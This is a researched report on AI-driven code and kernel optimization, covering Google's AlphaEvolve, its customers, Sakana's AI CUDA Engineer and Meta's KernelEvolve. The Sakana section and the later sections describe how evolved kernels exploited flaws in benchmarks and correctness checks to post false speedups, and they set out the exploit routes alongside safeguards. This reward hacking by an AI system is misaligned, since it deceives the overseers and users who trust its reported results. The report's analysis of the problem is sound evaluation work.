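Google does not appear to have published a newer figure for AlphaEvolve's effect on Gemini's training time. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria repeated the 23% and 1% figures in December 2025, when Google announced the cloud service. The developers' review of the first year, by Novikov and colleagues, lists several new uses inside Google but gives no figure for Gemini training, and neither does the July 2026 post by Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius. So it is unknown whether later Gemini models still use the 2025 heuristic, or whether Google has rerun the search for newer chips.

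Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, made a broader claim that November. He told the Financial Times that AI systems had sped up work on Gemini by helping to develop their successors, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* notes that he didn't explain how Google applies this, and uses the 23% speedup from 2025 as its example instead.

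The newer figures measure AI's role in writing code and overall training speed, not the savings from AlphaEvolve. Google states in its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon that AI writes more than 75% of the code at Google DeepMind, and that 11.9% of code changes in September 2026 involved very little human input, according to Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı*. AI-written code does not necessarily run faster. Google has also published results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark for training speed, in which 8,192 of its Ironwood TPUs reached the target quality in 1.70 minutes. Those runs trained benchmark models, and Google attributes the results to the joint design of its chips, networks and software, without giving a separate figure for AlphaEvolve.

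## AlphaEvolve on attention, scheduling, chips and customers' models

In a 2025 paper, Novikov and colleagues also reported using AlphaEvolve on three other parts of Google's infrastructure: attention, data-center scheduling and chip design. Google has since added work on compilers. Any of these could make AI training cheaper, but Google hasn't published how much training time or money they save. The other training figures come from customers of the cloud service. Klarna doubled the training speed of a large model, and Schrödinger, which makes software for chemists, roughly quadrupled the training speed of a different kind of model. These gains are far larger than Gemini's 1%, probably in large part because of differences in how much of the running time the search could affect and how well engineers had already tuned the code.

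### Attention: editing the compiler's output

FlashAttention is a widely used method that computes attention in blocks, so the chip doesn't have to write large intermediate tables to its main memory. Google implements it as a Pallas kernel, with JAX code around it that prepares the inputs and processes the outputs. The XLA compiler then translates all of this in stages, each producing an intermediate version of the program with more detail about how the hardware will run it.

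AlphaEvolve edited these intermediate versions directly. Engineers don't normally do this, because the format is meant for debugging and the compiler has already optimized the code. But the format exposes decisions that the original program leaves to the compiler, such as when to fetch data from memory and in what order to run operations.

The search covered one configuration of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Google runs this model on GPUs for inference, which means using a trained model rather than training it. The FlashAttention kernel became 32% faster and the code around it 15% faster, cutting their running times by 24% and 13%. Together, the two parts became between 15% and 32% faster, depending on how the running time divides between them. In its announcement, Google DeepMind gave the kernel's speedup as "up to" 32.5%, so it may be a best case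 rather than an average.

An edit here could easily have made the output wrong, unlike in the search on Gemini's kernel, where no candidate could change the result of the multiplication. The evaluator therefore compared each candidate with the original code on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The experts' review was important because random tests can miss errors that occur only on rare inputs. Novikov and colleagues don't report how much time the review took.

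This result has no direct effect on Gemini's training, which runs on TPUs. Training also requires a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, and an inference kernel doesn't do that. The kernel could indirectly help reinforcement learning, where a model generates many answers and learns from their scores, because generating the answers is inference. Google doesn't claim this benefit.

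### Scheduling: filling machines evenly

A system called Borg assigns computing jobs to the machines in Google's data centers. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job even if half of its processors are idle, so that capacity is stranded. For each job, Borg finds the machines with enough room and ranks them by a score. AlphaEvolve started from the scoring rule that Google was using and found this one:

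score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

where c is the job's CPU requirement divided by the machine's free CPU capacity, and m is the same ratio for memory. Borg prefers the machine with the highest score, although it also weighs other objectives.

Suppose a job needs 4 CPUs and 16 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 8 CPUs and 32 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. Machine B has 5 CPUs and 80 gigabytes free, so c is 0.8, m is 0.2 and the score is −(0.8 + 0.2 + 0.25 + 4) = −5.25. The job goes to machine A, which then has 4 CPUs and 16 gigabytes left, exactly enough for another job of the same size. Machine B would have had one CPU and 64 gigabytes left, a combination few jobs could use.

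The sum c + m is 1 on both machines, so their scores differ only because of the two ratios. The sum of the ratios is smallest when c equals m and grows quickly as one resource fills up faster than the other. The c + m term favours machines with more room. A machine where the job would take up 10% of both the free CPU capacity and the free memory scores −2.2.

Novikov and colleagues scored candidates in a simulator that used historical records of jobs and machines across Google's data centers. They then tested the winning rule on recent data that the search hadn't seen, and Google deployed it on all its machines. Measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results. On average, the rule recovers stranded capacity equal to 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

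Google hasn't published the measurements or their margin of error. It also considered using deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network to do the scoring. It chose AlphaEvolve's rule because the rule performed better and because engineers can read, debug and predict a short formula much more easily than a neural network.

The formula covers CPUs and memory but not accelerators, so it probably has little effect on how long a training run takes. The 0.7% and the 1% also cannot be added together, because the first is a share of Google's computing resources and the second is a share of Gemini's training time.

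### Chips: one small circuit and a larger claim

AlphaEvolve also worked on a circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit. It edited the circuit's description in Verilog, a hardware design language, aiming to reduce the circuit's area and power use. Engineers had already optimized this circuit heavily, but AlphaEvolve found a simple change that removed unnecessary bits. TPU designers checked that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google included the change in a TPU then in development.

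However, Novikov and colleagues add that the software that later turns Verilog into a physical design found the same improvement independently. So the finished chip would probably have been just as efficient without AlphaEvolve. They argue that finding such improvements earlier in the design process is still useful. They don't say how much area or power the change saved.

Google made a bolder claim in May 2026, in the developers' review of AlphaEvolve's first year. Novikov and colleagues quote Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, on a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next-generation TPUs. It is unclear whether he means a new circuit or the one from 2025, and the review gives no figures for area, power or speed.

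According to the same review, AlphaEvolve took two days to find better cache replacement policies, which decide what data to remove when a cache is full. Similar work had previously taken people months. Better chips would reduce the cost of every training run that uses them, so this may eventually matter more than the Gemini kernel, but Google has not yet published enough for outsiders to estimate the saving.

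### Compilers: Magellan

Compilers make many decisions about how a program should run, using heuristics written by experts. In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for better heuristics. Most of their tests were on LLVM, an open-source compiler for C++ and many other languages.

AlphaEvolve writes a heuristic in C++ but leaves some numbers open, such as the threshold at which a rule applies, so that a conventional tuning program can try different values. The evaluator rebuilds the compiler with the new heuristic, compiles a large program and measures that program's size or speed. When Chen and colleagues added the tuning program to one of their searches, the share of invalid candidates fell from over 65% to 13%.

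The work concentrated on function inlining, in which the compiler replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. This avoids the overhead of the call but can make the program larger. In a search for smaller programs that took a day and a half, AlphaEvolve found a heuristic that made one of Google's search applications 5.23% smaller than LLVM's standard heuristic did. With the tuning program, another search achieved a reduction of more than 5% in about five hours.

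The evolved heuristic has 143 lines of code, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's, though LLVM's has to serve more purposes. One of its main ideas is to inline functions that the program calls from only one place, because the compiler can then delete the original. It reduced the size of more than ten of Google's programs by an average of 8.79%. This figure is probably the source of Google's claim in May 2026 that AlphaEvolve's compiler work had reduced the storage footprint of software by "nearly 9%".

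Making programs faster was much harder. Chen and colleagues compared heuristics by how fast clang, LLVM's own C++ compiler, ran when compiled with them. Both the evolved heuristics and LLVM's own were tested on top of strong standard optimizations. A search with Gemini 2.5 Pro started from a heuristic that never inlined anything and got stuck 2.4% behind LLVM. The newer Gemini 3 Pro, with the same starting point, didn't overtake LLVM in about a week either. The search beat LLVM, by 0.61%, only when Gemini 3 Pro started from Gemini 2.5 Pro's best heuristic.

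Chen and colleagues also tried register allocation, the choice of which values to keep in the processor's fastest storage. Their best heuristic was 0.15% behind LLVM's, a result they describe as matching it.

Their work on XLA is more relevant to training, because XLA compiles JAX programs such as Gemini's. One experiment searched for ways to choose the most efficient of many equivalent versions of a computation and did 7% better than manually designed rules. Slides that LLVM (2025) published in October describe this result as preliminary. They also show that a model estimated the efficiency, so the 7% is not a measured speedup.

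The other XLA search looked for ways to divide a model's computation among several TPUs. A good division keeps communication between the chips low without exceeding their memory. Chen and colleagues used a Google contest on this problem, with 5 public cases for the search and 20 private ones for the final test. At the time of the slides, AlphaEvolve's solution would have placed fourth among 20 teams. The paper describes the result after a week of search as comparable to the top entries. The contest's organizers were still integrating the solution into XLA, so its effect on a real training run is unknown.

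### Klarna: twice the training speed

Klarna used AlphaEvolve on a large transformer that it trains on payment data. Google Cloud's speaker page for *Rex Lin*, the data scientist who led the project, says Klarna's models are trained on billions of payment events. Training throughput, the amount of data processed per second, doubled, so a run with the same number of training steps takes half as long. Klarna says the model's quality also improved.

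The search also had to keep Klarna's results reproducible down to the last bit because of financial regulation, according to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026). GPU programs often add numbers in a varying order, which can change the last digits of the result, and preventing this can slow training. If reproducibility had made Klarna's old code much slower, AlphaEvolve may have had more room to improve it, but Klarna hasn't published enough detail to check this.

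Klarna's engineers, quoted by Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, credit "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried". They may mean the model's architecture, the structure of the training software or both. If AlphaEvolve changed the model itself, part of the gain may be in algorithmic efficiency, and we would need to know how Klarna measured quality.

The statement doesn't give the hardware, the size of the model or the speed of the original code relative to the chips' peak. The code became twice as fast, so if the amount of arithmetic stayed the same, the original must have run at less than half of the peak speed. Many well-tuned training runs also do, so the original code wasn't necessarily bad.

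### Schrödinger: four times the training speed

More is known about Schrödinger's starting code. The company trains machine-learned force fields, neural networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Chemists use these networks to simulate molecules faster than they could with quantum-mechanical calculations.

*How Schrödinger sped up molecular discovery by 4x with Alphaevolve* (Sanu and Nawalgaria, 2026) identifies the Ewald summation, which adds up long-range interactions between atoms, as the main bottleneck. Schrödinger's version was written in the machine learning library PyTorch and often relied on simple loops that ran slowly in large simulations. AlphaEvolve replaced these loops with matrix multiplications that process many items at once. The score, based on the inverse of the running time, rose from 7.9 to nearly 30. Every accepted program also had to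 pass tests, including simulations of disordered water.

Schrödinger reports a speedup of about four times for both training and inference. Making a whole training run four times as fast requires removing 75% of its running time, so the code that AlphaEvolve improved must have taken up at least that much. If the scores refer to the Ewald summation alone, that calculation became about 3.8 times as fast and must have taken up nearly all of the training time. Gemini's kernel, by comparison, took up only about 5% of training time.

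Rewriting simple loops as large matrix multiplications is a standard way to speed up code on accelerators. Sanu and Nawalgaria point out that no established method existed for doing this with Schrödinger's calculation, so the rewrite may still have been difficult. Only 40 of 5,000 candidates were initially both correct and faster than the original. But the starting code clearly left a lot of room for improvement.

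### How much a weak starting point explains

The customers' savings look less extraordinary next to the saving within Gemini's kernel than next to the overall saving of 1%. AlphaEvolve sped up the kernel by 23%, which cut its running time by about 19%. Klarna saved about 50% and Schrödinger about 75%, but their improvements affected most or all of the training run.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* reports searches on two libraries for computing on encrypted data, both on the same type of TPU. In Jaxite, the main operation became 2.5 times as fast. The largest single improvement came from removing an unnecessary conversion between number formats, which cut the running time from 6.29 to 3.35 milliseconds. In CROSS, which already had state-of-the-art throughput, two operations became only 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast. The quality of the starting code may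 explain the difference, but the libraries also perform different calculations.

The table converts the main speed results into running time saved:

| What AlphaEvolve improved | Starting code | Running time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Schrödinger's training | Simple PyTorch loops | About 75% |
| Main operation in Jaxite | Expert code with an unnecessary conversion | 60% |
| Klarna's training | Not described | About 50% |
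| FlashAttention kernel | Compiler-optimized code | 24% |
| Two operations in CROSS | State-of-the-art library | 15% and 24% |
| Gemini's kernel | Experts' heuristic | About 19% |
| clang, through LLVM's inlining | Decades of manual tuning | 0.6% |

The savings are generally smaller where the starting code was better, which suggests that less optimized starting code explains a good part of the customers' gains. This inference is fairly strong for Schrödinger, because Google has described its original loops, but for Klarna it is only a plausible guess.

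The size of Magellan's improvement also depends on the baseline. Its 8.79% reduction in program size is relative to LLVM's standard heuristic, but Google was already using a neural network for the same decisions, and this network had achieved an average reduction of 8.52%. AlphaEvolve's heuristic made programs only about 0.3% smaller than the network did. Its main advantage over the network is that it is ordinary C++ code, which is easier to maintain.

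Some of the other customers' results fit this pattern less well. FM Logistic reported a moderate gain, improving its warehouse routes by 10.4% over what it calls an "already highly optimized baseline". But Kinaxis, which makes supply-chain software, says AlphaEvolve cut the running time of "highly mature" algorithms by more than 90% on benchmark data. Those algorithms may have been mature in the quality of their forecasts but still slow. If they were already fast, AlphaEvolve can sometimes find very large gains even in good code.

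The published results are probably not typical either. InfoQ points out that all the customer figures come from Google or its customers, and that there are no independent benchmarks. Google chose these cases to advertise a product, so we don't know how many other customers gained little or nothing.

A company that starts with inefficient code still saves money on training, but the weak starting point limits how often it can repeat the gain. Schrödinger can replace its slow loops only once. It next plans to use AlphaEvolve on custom GPU kernels, to test whether the generated code can beat code written by human engineers.

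## Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer and speedups that did not hold

In February 2025, three months before Google announced AlphaEvolve, the Japanese startup Sakana AI published a system that used code evolution to write GPU kernels. Sakana claimed its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code. Within days, an outside user found that some of the kernels' scores came from a flaw in the test, and the company apologized.

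### From PyTorch to evolved kernels

A researcher builds a network in PyTorch as a series of operations, and PyTorch runs ready-made kernels for them. A custom kernel can be faster, for instance by combining two operations in one pass so that it doesn't have to write the intermediate result to main memory. Few engineers have the skills to write such kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs.

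*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with four stages. A language model first rewrites the PyTorch code in a form that lists all the operation's inputs explicitly, and then translates it into CUDA. If the kernel doesn't compile or gives a wrong result, the model tries again with a summary of the error. The system then runs an evolutionary search for faster kernels, starting from the working one. In the last stage, it adds fast kernels for similar operations to the prompt, so a trick from one task can help with another.

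Each round of the search used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to produce four candidate kernels. The prompt contained up to five earlier correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest to help the model infer which changes had worked. Producing one kernel took less than two hours and cost about $15 in language model fees.

### KernelBench

Sakana took its tasks from KernelBench, a set of 250 PyTorch programs on which Meta later tested its own kernel search. The 100 tasks at level 1 are single operations, such as a matrix multiplication, the 100 at level 2 are short sequences of operations, and the 50 at level 3 are complete networks. The test runs each kernel and the original PyTorch program, then compares their outputs and running times.

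*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) scores a system by fast_p, the percentage of its kernels that are correct and more than *p* times as fast as the baseline. Because fast_p only counts kernels, a false speedup of 100 times adds no more to the score at *p* = 2 than a true speedup of 3 times, but it would raise an average speedup far more.

METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, removed trivial or abnormal tasks from KernelBench before using it, although Ouyang and colleagues had expected progress on the benchmark to translate directly into faster practical kernels. Lange and colleagues knew METR had removed these tasks but kept all 250 to make comparison with the original results simple.

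### The claims and the correction

Sakana reported ratios of old to new running time, so 1.52 means a speedup of 52% and saves 34% of the time. It compared its kernels with ordinary PyTorch and with PyTorch's compiler, which optimizes a program automatically:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median ratio to ordinary PyTorch | 1.13 | 1.54 | 1.29 | 1.34 |
| Median ratio to compiled PyTorch | 2.53 | 1.45 | 0.92 | 1.49 |
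| Tasks at least as fast as ordinary PyTorch | 63 | 93 | 30 | 186 |
| Tasks at least as fast as compiled PyTorch | 69 | 61 | 19 | 149 |

The largest reported speedups were for single operations. The project page by Lange and colleagues lists speedups of 381 times for one normalization operation and 147 times for multiplying triangular matrices. Complete networks gained much less. Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that two image-recognition networks ran 1.24 and 1.4 times as fast.

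Sakana also released about 30,000 of the generated kernels, including some 17,000 that had passed its test, so anyone with a suitable GPU could check them. A Twitter user did, and some turned out to be bogus, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). In an amended version of their report, Lange and colleagues credit the user, @main_horse, and explain that a memory flaw in the evaluation code had let kernels avoid the correctness check "in a small percentage of cases". In its apology, quoted by Halfacree, the company said this happened in "a number of cases" and that the system could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks.

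Neither statement gives a count. The amended report still includes claimed ratios of 50 or more for some operations, and it does not identify which results the flaw affected. Sakana had also had an earlier warning. According to Halfacree's original article, written before the apology, the company had already thrown out some early results because kernels had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run.

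David Ha, Sakana's chief executive, later said that preliminary corrected results were "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, a headline summary of a Nikkei Asia report. The original median speedup ratio of 1.34 was already within this range, equivalent to ratios of 1.1 to 2, because a few implausibly high results barely affect a median. The correction mainly removed the extreme results that had made the announcement famous.

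Techmeme's headline refers to faster training, but Lange and colleagues optimized only the forward pass, in which a network computes its output. Training also requires a backward pass, which usually involves about twice as much arithmetic. Even if every reported speedup had been real, Sakana would not have shown that it could make training cheaper.

### How a speed test can mislead

A search is much more likely to exploit a flaw in the test than a single attempt is. If one edit in 1,000 exploits the flaw, a search with 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of producing at least one such program. That program then gets a very high score, becomes a parent, and serves as an example in later prompts. Sakana's system also reused fast kernels across tasks, so an exploit found on one task could spread to others. NIST, the US standards agency, calls evaluator exploitation by its more common name, reward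 hacking.

In September 2025, Sakana's researchers published a fuller account of what can go wrong, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). It reports that METR had found about 40 KernelBench tasks problematic. In some, the correct output barely changes from one random input to the next, so a kernel can skip most of the work and still pass. Such a kernel may be correct for the task as written, but it is useless in a real network.

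A correctness check must also allow for rounding errors. When the right answers are tiny, a wrong answer can fall within the allowed error. *The FM Agent* (2025), which describes another search for faster kernels, tightened KernelBench's tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 for its own tests.

Timings of small kernels can also mislead, because the CPU can take longer to launch an operation than the GPU takes to run it. Suppose the CPU takes 20 microseconds and the GPU then takes 5. A kernel that halves the GPU's time cuts the total from 25 microseconds to 22.5, a measured speedup of only 11%. A candidate that halves the CPU's time cuts the total to 15, a speedup of 67%, though the GPU does the same work. In a real training run, the CPU can often prepare the next operation while the GPU is busy, so much of the 67% gain may disappear.

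Measurements also vary from run to run, so a search that picks the fastest candidate partly selects for lucky timings. If timings scatter by 2% around the true value, the best of 1,000 equally fast kernels will typically look about 6% faster than the rest. To reduce this noise, *The FM Agent* increased the number of timed runs per kernel from 10 to 128 and the warm-up runs before them from 1 to 32.

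Even an accurately measured speedup can be meaningless if the baseline is slow. In Sakana's table, the median kernel for a complete network was 29% faster than ordinary PyTorch but slower than compiled PyTorch. At level 1, which covers simple operations, ordinary PyTorch was the faster baseline because compiling often doesn't speed up such operations. A fair comparison uses whichever version is faster on each task.

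In *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case from a kernel-writing contest. One of their kernels ran 7,970 times as fast as the PyTorch reference, but only 1.12 times as fast as the version in FlashInfer, a library of optimized kernels. Only the second figure is much help in estimating what the kernel would save a company that already uses good software.

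### What held up in the later tests

In the September paper, Lange and colleagues first ran a new version of their system on the 200 tasks at levels 1 and 2. The resulting kernels averaged 3.13 times the speed of the baseline. When they excluded all contaminated tasks, the average fell to 1.49. Some of the excluded kernels had false speedups of 50 to 120 times. If the average is an ordinary mean, one kernel with a false speedup of 100 times raises it by about 0.5, so three or four such kernels could account for most of the drop.

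The 1.49 figure is the best available indication of how much of the apparent improvement came from bad tests, and it fits Ha's range. It is not an exact correction of the 3.13, because it covers fewer tasks, and a legitimate kernel might have achieved a real gain on some of the excluded ones.

Lange and colleagues then built a new benchmark, robust-kbench. It tests each kernel with several sets of starting parameters and several input configurations, so code that suits only one case is less likely to pass. It measures time in more than one way and uses profiling tools to examine what the kernel does on the chip. The tasks come from real workloads, including a small image classifier and a Llama language model, and cover both the forward and backward passes.

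On twelve of these tasks, the evolved kernels reached up to 2.5 times the speed of ordinary PyTorch in the forward pass. Gains were smaller in the backward pass, which Lange and colleagues describe as much harder to optimize. They suggest that the models may have seen little backward-pass code in training, and that merging operations is more complicated when the backward pass has to recompute intermediate results.

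The search still timed each kernel on one input shape. When the researchers tried other shapes afterwards, kernels for two simple operations lost some of their advantage, while a kernel for a block of an image-recognition network kept it. Google addressed the same risk by holding back half of the input shapes for the Gemini kernel.

The new system also used language models to review candidate kernels before testing them on a GPU. Of every eight proposals, it tested the four that looked most likely to be correct. The reviewing models judged compilation errors correctly 82% of the time, memory errors 80% and numerical errors 73%, on small sets of about 30 kernels each. With this filtering, the share of valid kernels in forward-pass searches rose from 55–70% to 80–85%. This saves GPU time, but the models misjudge too many numerical cases to replace an actual comparison of outputs.

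### Safeguards in 2026

More recent kernel searches build some of these lessons into the score. In the contest that Shui and colleagues entered, the score for an operation was

score = c × average of (baseline time / kernel time),

where the average runs over all test workloads, and c is 1 if the kernel is correct on every one of them and 0 otherwise. A single wrong result therefore wipes out the whole score. The baseline was FlashInfer, and each operation had between 19 and 128 workloads. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *K-Search*, likewise give incorrect kernels a score of zero and measure speed against a state-of-the-art baseline.

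Shui and colleagues kept the testing software separate from the part of their system that decides what to try next. Each candidate kernel first ran on selected workloads against a baseline timed in the same round, and it replaced the current best kernel only if it was faster over the full set of workloads. The final kernels ran 1.12 to 29.68 times as fast as FlashInfer on five operations. These are the team's own measurements under the contest's rules, not official scores, but they suggest that a very large speedup doesn't always mean the test is broken. The biggest gains came in sparse attention, where the new kernels avoided work that the old ones did.

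*KernelBrain* (Che and Peng, 2026) tests candidate kernels in stages, as AlphaEvolve can. Each must compile and give the right output before the system times it. Later stages use more repetitions and a wider range of input shapes. On six operations, the results were far from Sakana's original claims. Kernels for one type of convolution reached 6.72 times PyTorch's speed, but those for softmax, a step in attention, reached only about 1.3 times, and a merged linear layer remained slower than PyTorch.

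Google warns AlphaEvolve customers about the same problem. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises them to use fixed random seeds, which make scores repeatable, and to check the winning programs on held-out data. Fixed seeds make the held-out check more important, because a candidate program can adapt to test inputs that never change.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses this kind of check to study the problem. It covers thousands of runs by three leading models on GPU kernels and other algorithms, and withholds a set of realistic tasks from the agents.

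Better benchmarks are also appearing. *D2K-Bench* (2026) cites several, including KernelBench-Verified, whose subtitle is about whether generated kernels "actually beat PyTorch". But flawed tests remain common in related fields. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 command-line tasks for AI agents. They found that leading models, given only the task description, could exploit the tests for 323 of the tasks (16%).

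Google avoided much of this trouble with the Gemini kernel by letting AlphaEvolve choose only block sizes, which cannot make the result wrong. This also narrowed the search, because changing block sizes can't merge two operations into one kernel. Sakana's median speedup over ordinary PyTorch was highest on level 2 tasks, which are sequences of operations that a kernel can merge.

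## Meta's KernelEvolve: kernel search in production at a second company

Meta has language models write whole kernels, whereas Google's search on the Gemini kernel could change only block sizes. Meta runs the resulting kernels in the models that choose ads for Facebook and Instagram. *KernelEvolve* (2025, revised July 2026), by a team led by Gang Liao and Gaoxiang Liu, describes the system. Meta credits the system with raising one ads model's training throughput by over 25% and another's inference throughput by over 60%. But much of the team's case for it is that Meta needs far more kernels than its specialists can write.

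### More kernels than specialists can write

Meta often has more than 1,500 ads-ranking models in use. Simple models first cut millions of possible ads down to thousands, and heavier ones then rank the last few hundred. The models rely on over 200 preprocessing operators, which turn raw data into numbers that a neural network can use. One of them sorts continuous values, such as ages, into bins.

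All this runs on Nvidia and AMD GPUs and on MTIA, Meta's own accelerator. A kernel tuned for one chip may run badly on another, or not at all. The KernelEvolve team estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks per kernel for each platform. At that rate, 200 operators on five types of chip would take one engineer roughly 40 to 150 years, while a new generation of hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months.

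A missing kernel can cause more trouble than a slow one. If an accelerator has no kernel for one preprocessing operator, Meta may have to do the preprocessing on separate CPU servers and send the results over the network. In one deployment, 99% of requests finished within 61 milliseconds without these extra servers and within 97 milliseconds with them. In the faster set-up, the machine that sent the request did the preprocessing, rather than the MTIA chip, so the comparison doesn't directly test KernelEvolve.

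### How KernelEvolve writes a kernel

An engineer specifies the operator, the chip and a performance goal. The search then builds a tree of candidate kernels, in which each branch leads from a kernel to a rewritten version. It can always expand the best kernel so far, evolve a varied population, or use Monte Carlo tree search, which divides its effort between promising branches and ones it has hardly explored. Each correct kernel receives

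score = running time of compiled PyTorch / running time of the kernel,

and an incorrect one scores zero. The next prompt can include the history of a kernel's ancestors, of its siblings, or of both. It can also leave the history out, which according to Meta's *KernelEvolve* post (2026) helps when the search is stuck.

A coding agent writes each candidate kernel. For one simple operation, it took 20 steps of reading, editing and checking files to finish a kernel. AlphaEvolve's models instead write each edit in reply to a single prompt. The agent can run on Claude 4.5, GPT-5 or Meta's own models.

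Meta doesn't publish documentation for its MTIA chip, so none of the outside models learned about it in training. Without help, they write GPU-style code that fails to compile or gives wrong results. KernelEvolve therefore keeps a library of at least 100 documents on the chips, along with general advice, and retrieves whatever is relevant to the problem. For instance, if profiling shows that a kernel on an Nvidia H100 is waiting for memory, the agent gets the pages on that chip's memory features. A language model also turns the profiling data into a short report on what is slowing the kernel down, and the next prompt includes that report.

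KernelEvolve mainly writes Triton, a Python-based language that works on all three kinds of chip. Meta lists six other languages, including CUDA and a version of C++ for MTIA.

To check a kernel, the system runs it and a PyTorch reference on the same inputs and compares the outputs. Its rules forbid shortcuts such as calling a ready-made library. Meta describes the check as "bitwise", which would mean identical to the last bit, but the KernelEvolve team describes a tolerance, which for one convolution kernel was a relative error of 0.05% plus a small absolute error. Each generated file also contains the PyTorch reference and the code that creates the test inputs, so a candidate file could in principle contain an easier test unless Meta checks those parts separately.

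*Experience Graphs* (Liao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version of KernelEvolve lost progress when it crashed and couldn't systematically reuse results from earlier searches. The paper proposes keeping every attempt in a shared database. In a controlled study, searches with access to earlier solutions reached a target speedup about ten times faster, and their language model cost per valid kernel was 52% lower. However, a search that starts from an old solution may explore fewer new designs.

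### Correct kernels on three kinds of chip

The KernelEvolve team tested the system on 160 basic PyTorch operators, each on an Nvidia H100, an AMD MI350 and an MTIA v3. All 480 kernels were correct. Its kernels for all 250 KernelBench tasks were also correct, but that result is weaker evidence because the benchmark has known flaws. PyTorch's *KernelAgent*, an open system, also passes all 250 tasks.

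A correct kernel can still be slower than PyTorch. Meta claims that every KernelBench kernel also beat its PyTorch reference, which is a stronger claim than the one in the paper. The paper plots the searches for six of the basic operators, and only four of those searches ended with a kernel faster than PyTorch. The cosine kernel reached about three times PyTorch's speed, but the addition kernel was still 30% below it after 50 steps.

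In *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs*, Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues (2025) built a second Meta system, TritorX, and tested it more strictly. TritorX tries to produce correct MTIA kernels for as much of PyTorch's operator library as possible, without optimizing for speed. They excluded 61 operators, such as those that need complex numbers, which MTIA doesn't support. For 481 of the remaining 568 operators (84.7%), TritorX produced kernels that passed every applicable test in PyTorch's own suite. The 568 operators had more than 20,000 tests in total, about 35 each.

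The two success rates aren't directly comparable, because KernelEvolve's 160 operators were relatively simple and TritorX used only open models. Still, TritorX's 84.7% is probably the better indication of how close Meta is to automatically generating all the kernels for a new chip.

### How fast the kernels are

The KernelEvolve paper reports kernels that ran 1.25 to 17 times as fast as PyTorch on Meta's workloads. The 17-fold speedup was on the backward pass of a normalization operation on MTIA, so it is relevant to training.

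The best-documented kernel is a one-dimensional convolution, which slides small filters along a user's history of events to find patterns. PyTorch's standard version launches five kernels, three of which only rearrange data. KernelEvolve's version needs two. Engineers already had a common workaround, which is to treat the history as a two-dimensional image so that PyTorch can use better-optimized code. The table gives the speed of KernelEvolve's kernel relative to both, for 16-bit numbers and the input shape Meta uses in production:

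| Chip | Relative to standard PyTorch | Relative to the workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 1.77 | 1.35 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2.30 | 1.62 |
| AMD MI300 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| MTIA v3 | 6.54 | 4.71 |

The improvement over the workaround is by far the largest on MTIA, where the existing libraries are less mature. As with AlphaEvolve's customers, weaker starting code left more room for improvement.

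The team also timed the kernel on an H100 with 32-bit numbers, which Meta uses for training, and found it 1.73 times as fast as standard PyTorch and 1.30 times as fast as the workaround. At two smaller batch sizes it was slightly slower than the workaround, and on a much larger shape that the search hadn't targeted, it took more than twice as long. Meta's software falls back on the old code in such cases, so they don't slow down its models.

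Some of the headline speedups overstate the gain in normal use. The overview lists a speedup of 2.5 times for one block of a ranking model, but the kernel reached this only with small batches. At the production batch size of 1,024, it was about 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as PyTorch. Another kernel, which shortens users' event histories, was 9.8 times as fast as the PyTorch code it replaced in one production configuration, but only twice as fast in an end-to-end benchmark. That PyTorch code processed the features one at a time in a loop.

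### What whole models gained

The throughput gain of over 60% is for inference with Andromeda, an ads model, on Nvidia GPUs. The baseline already used PyTorch's compiler and Nvidia's libraries. The gain of over 25% is for training an ads model on MTIA, but Meta doesn't name the model or the baseline. A 60% increase in throughput cuts the time for the same work by 37.5%, and a 25% increase cuts it by 20%.

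Meta's 20% saving in training time is far larger than the 1% Google reported for Gemini, but Meta replaced several kinds of kernel on a chip whose software is still new. If the new kernels were twice as fast on average, the old ones must have taken 40% of the training time, compared with about 5% for Gemini's kernel. The 20% figure covers a single model, so Meta's total training bill didn't necessarily fall by a fifth.

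Meta says KernelEvolve does in hours what took experts weeks. Like Google's claim, this doesn't count the human work around the search, such as writing the chip documentation. Human guidance during the search can also make the resulting kernels much faster. In the kernel contest that Shui and colleagues entered for the Chinese company Baidu, people chose reference code and redirected the search when it got stuck. Kernels from a fully automatic search were 1.35 to 13.25 times slower than the guided ones, and two of the five were slower than the baseline.

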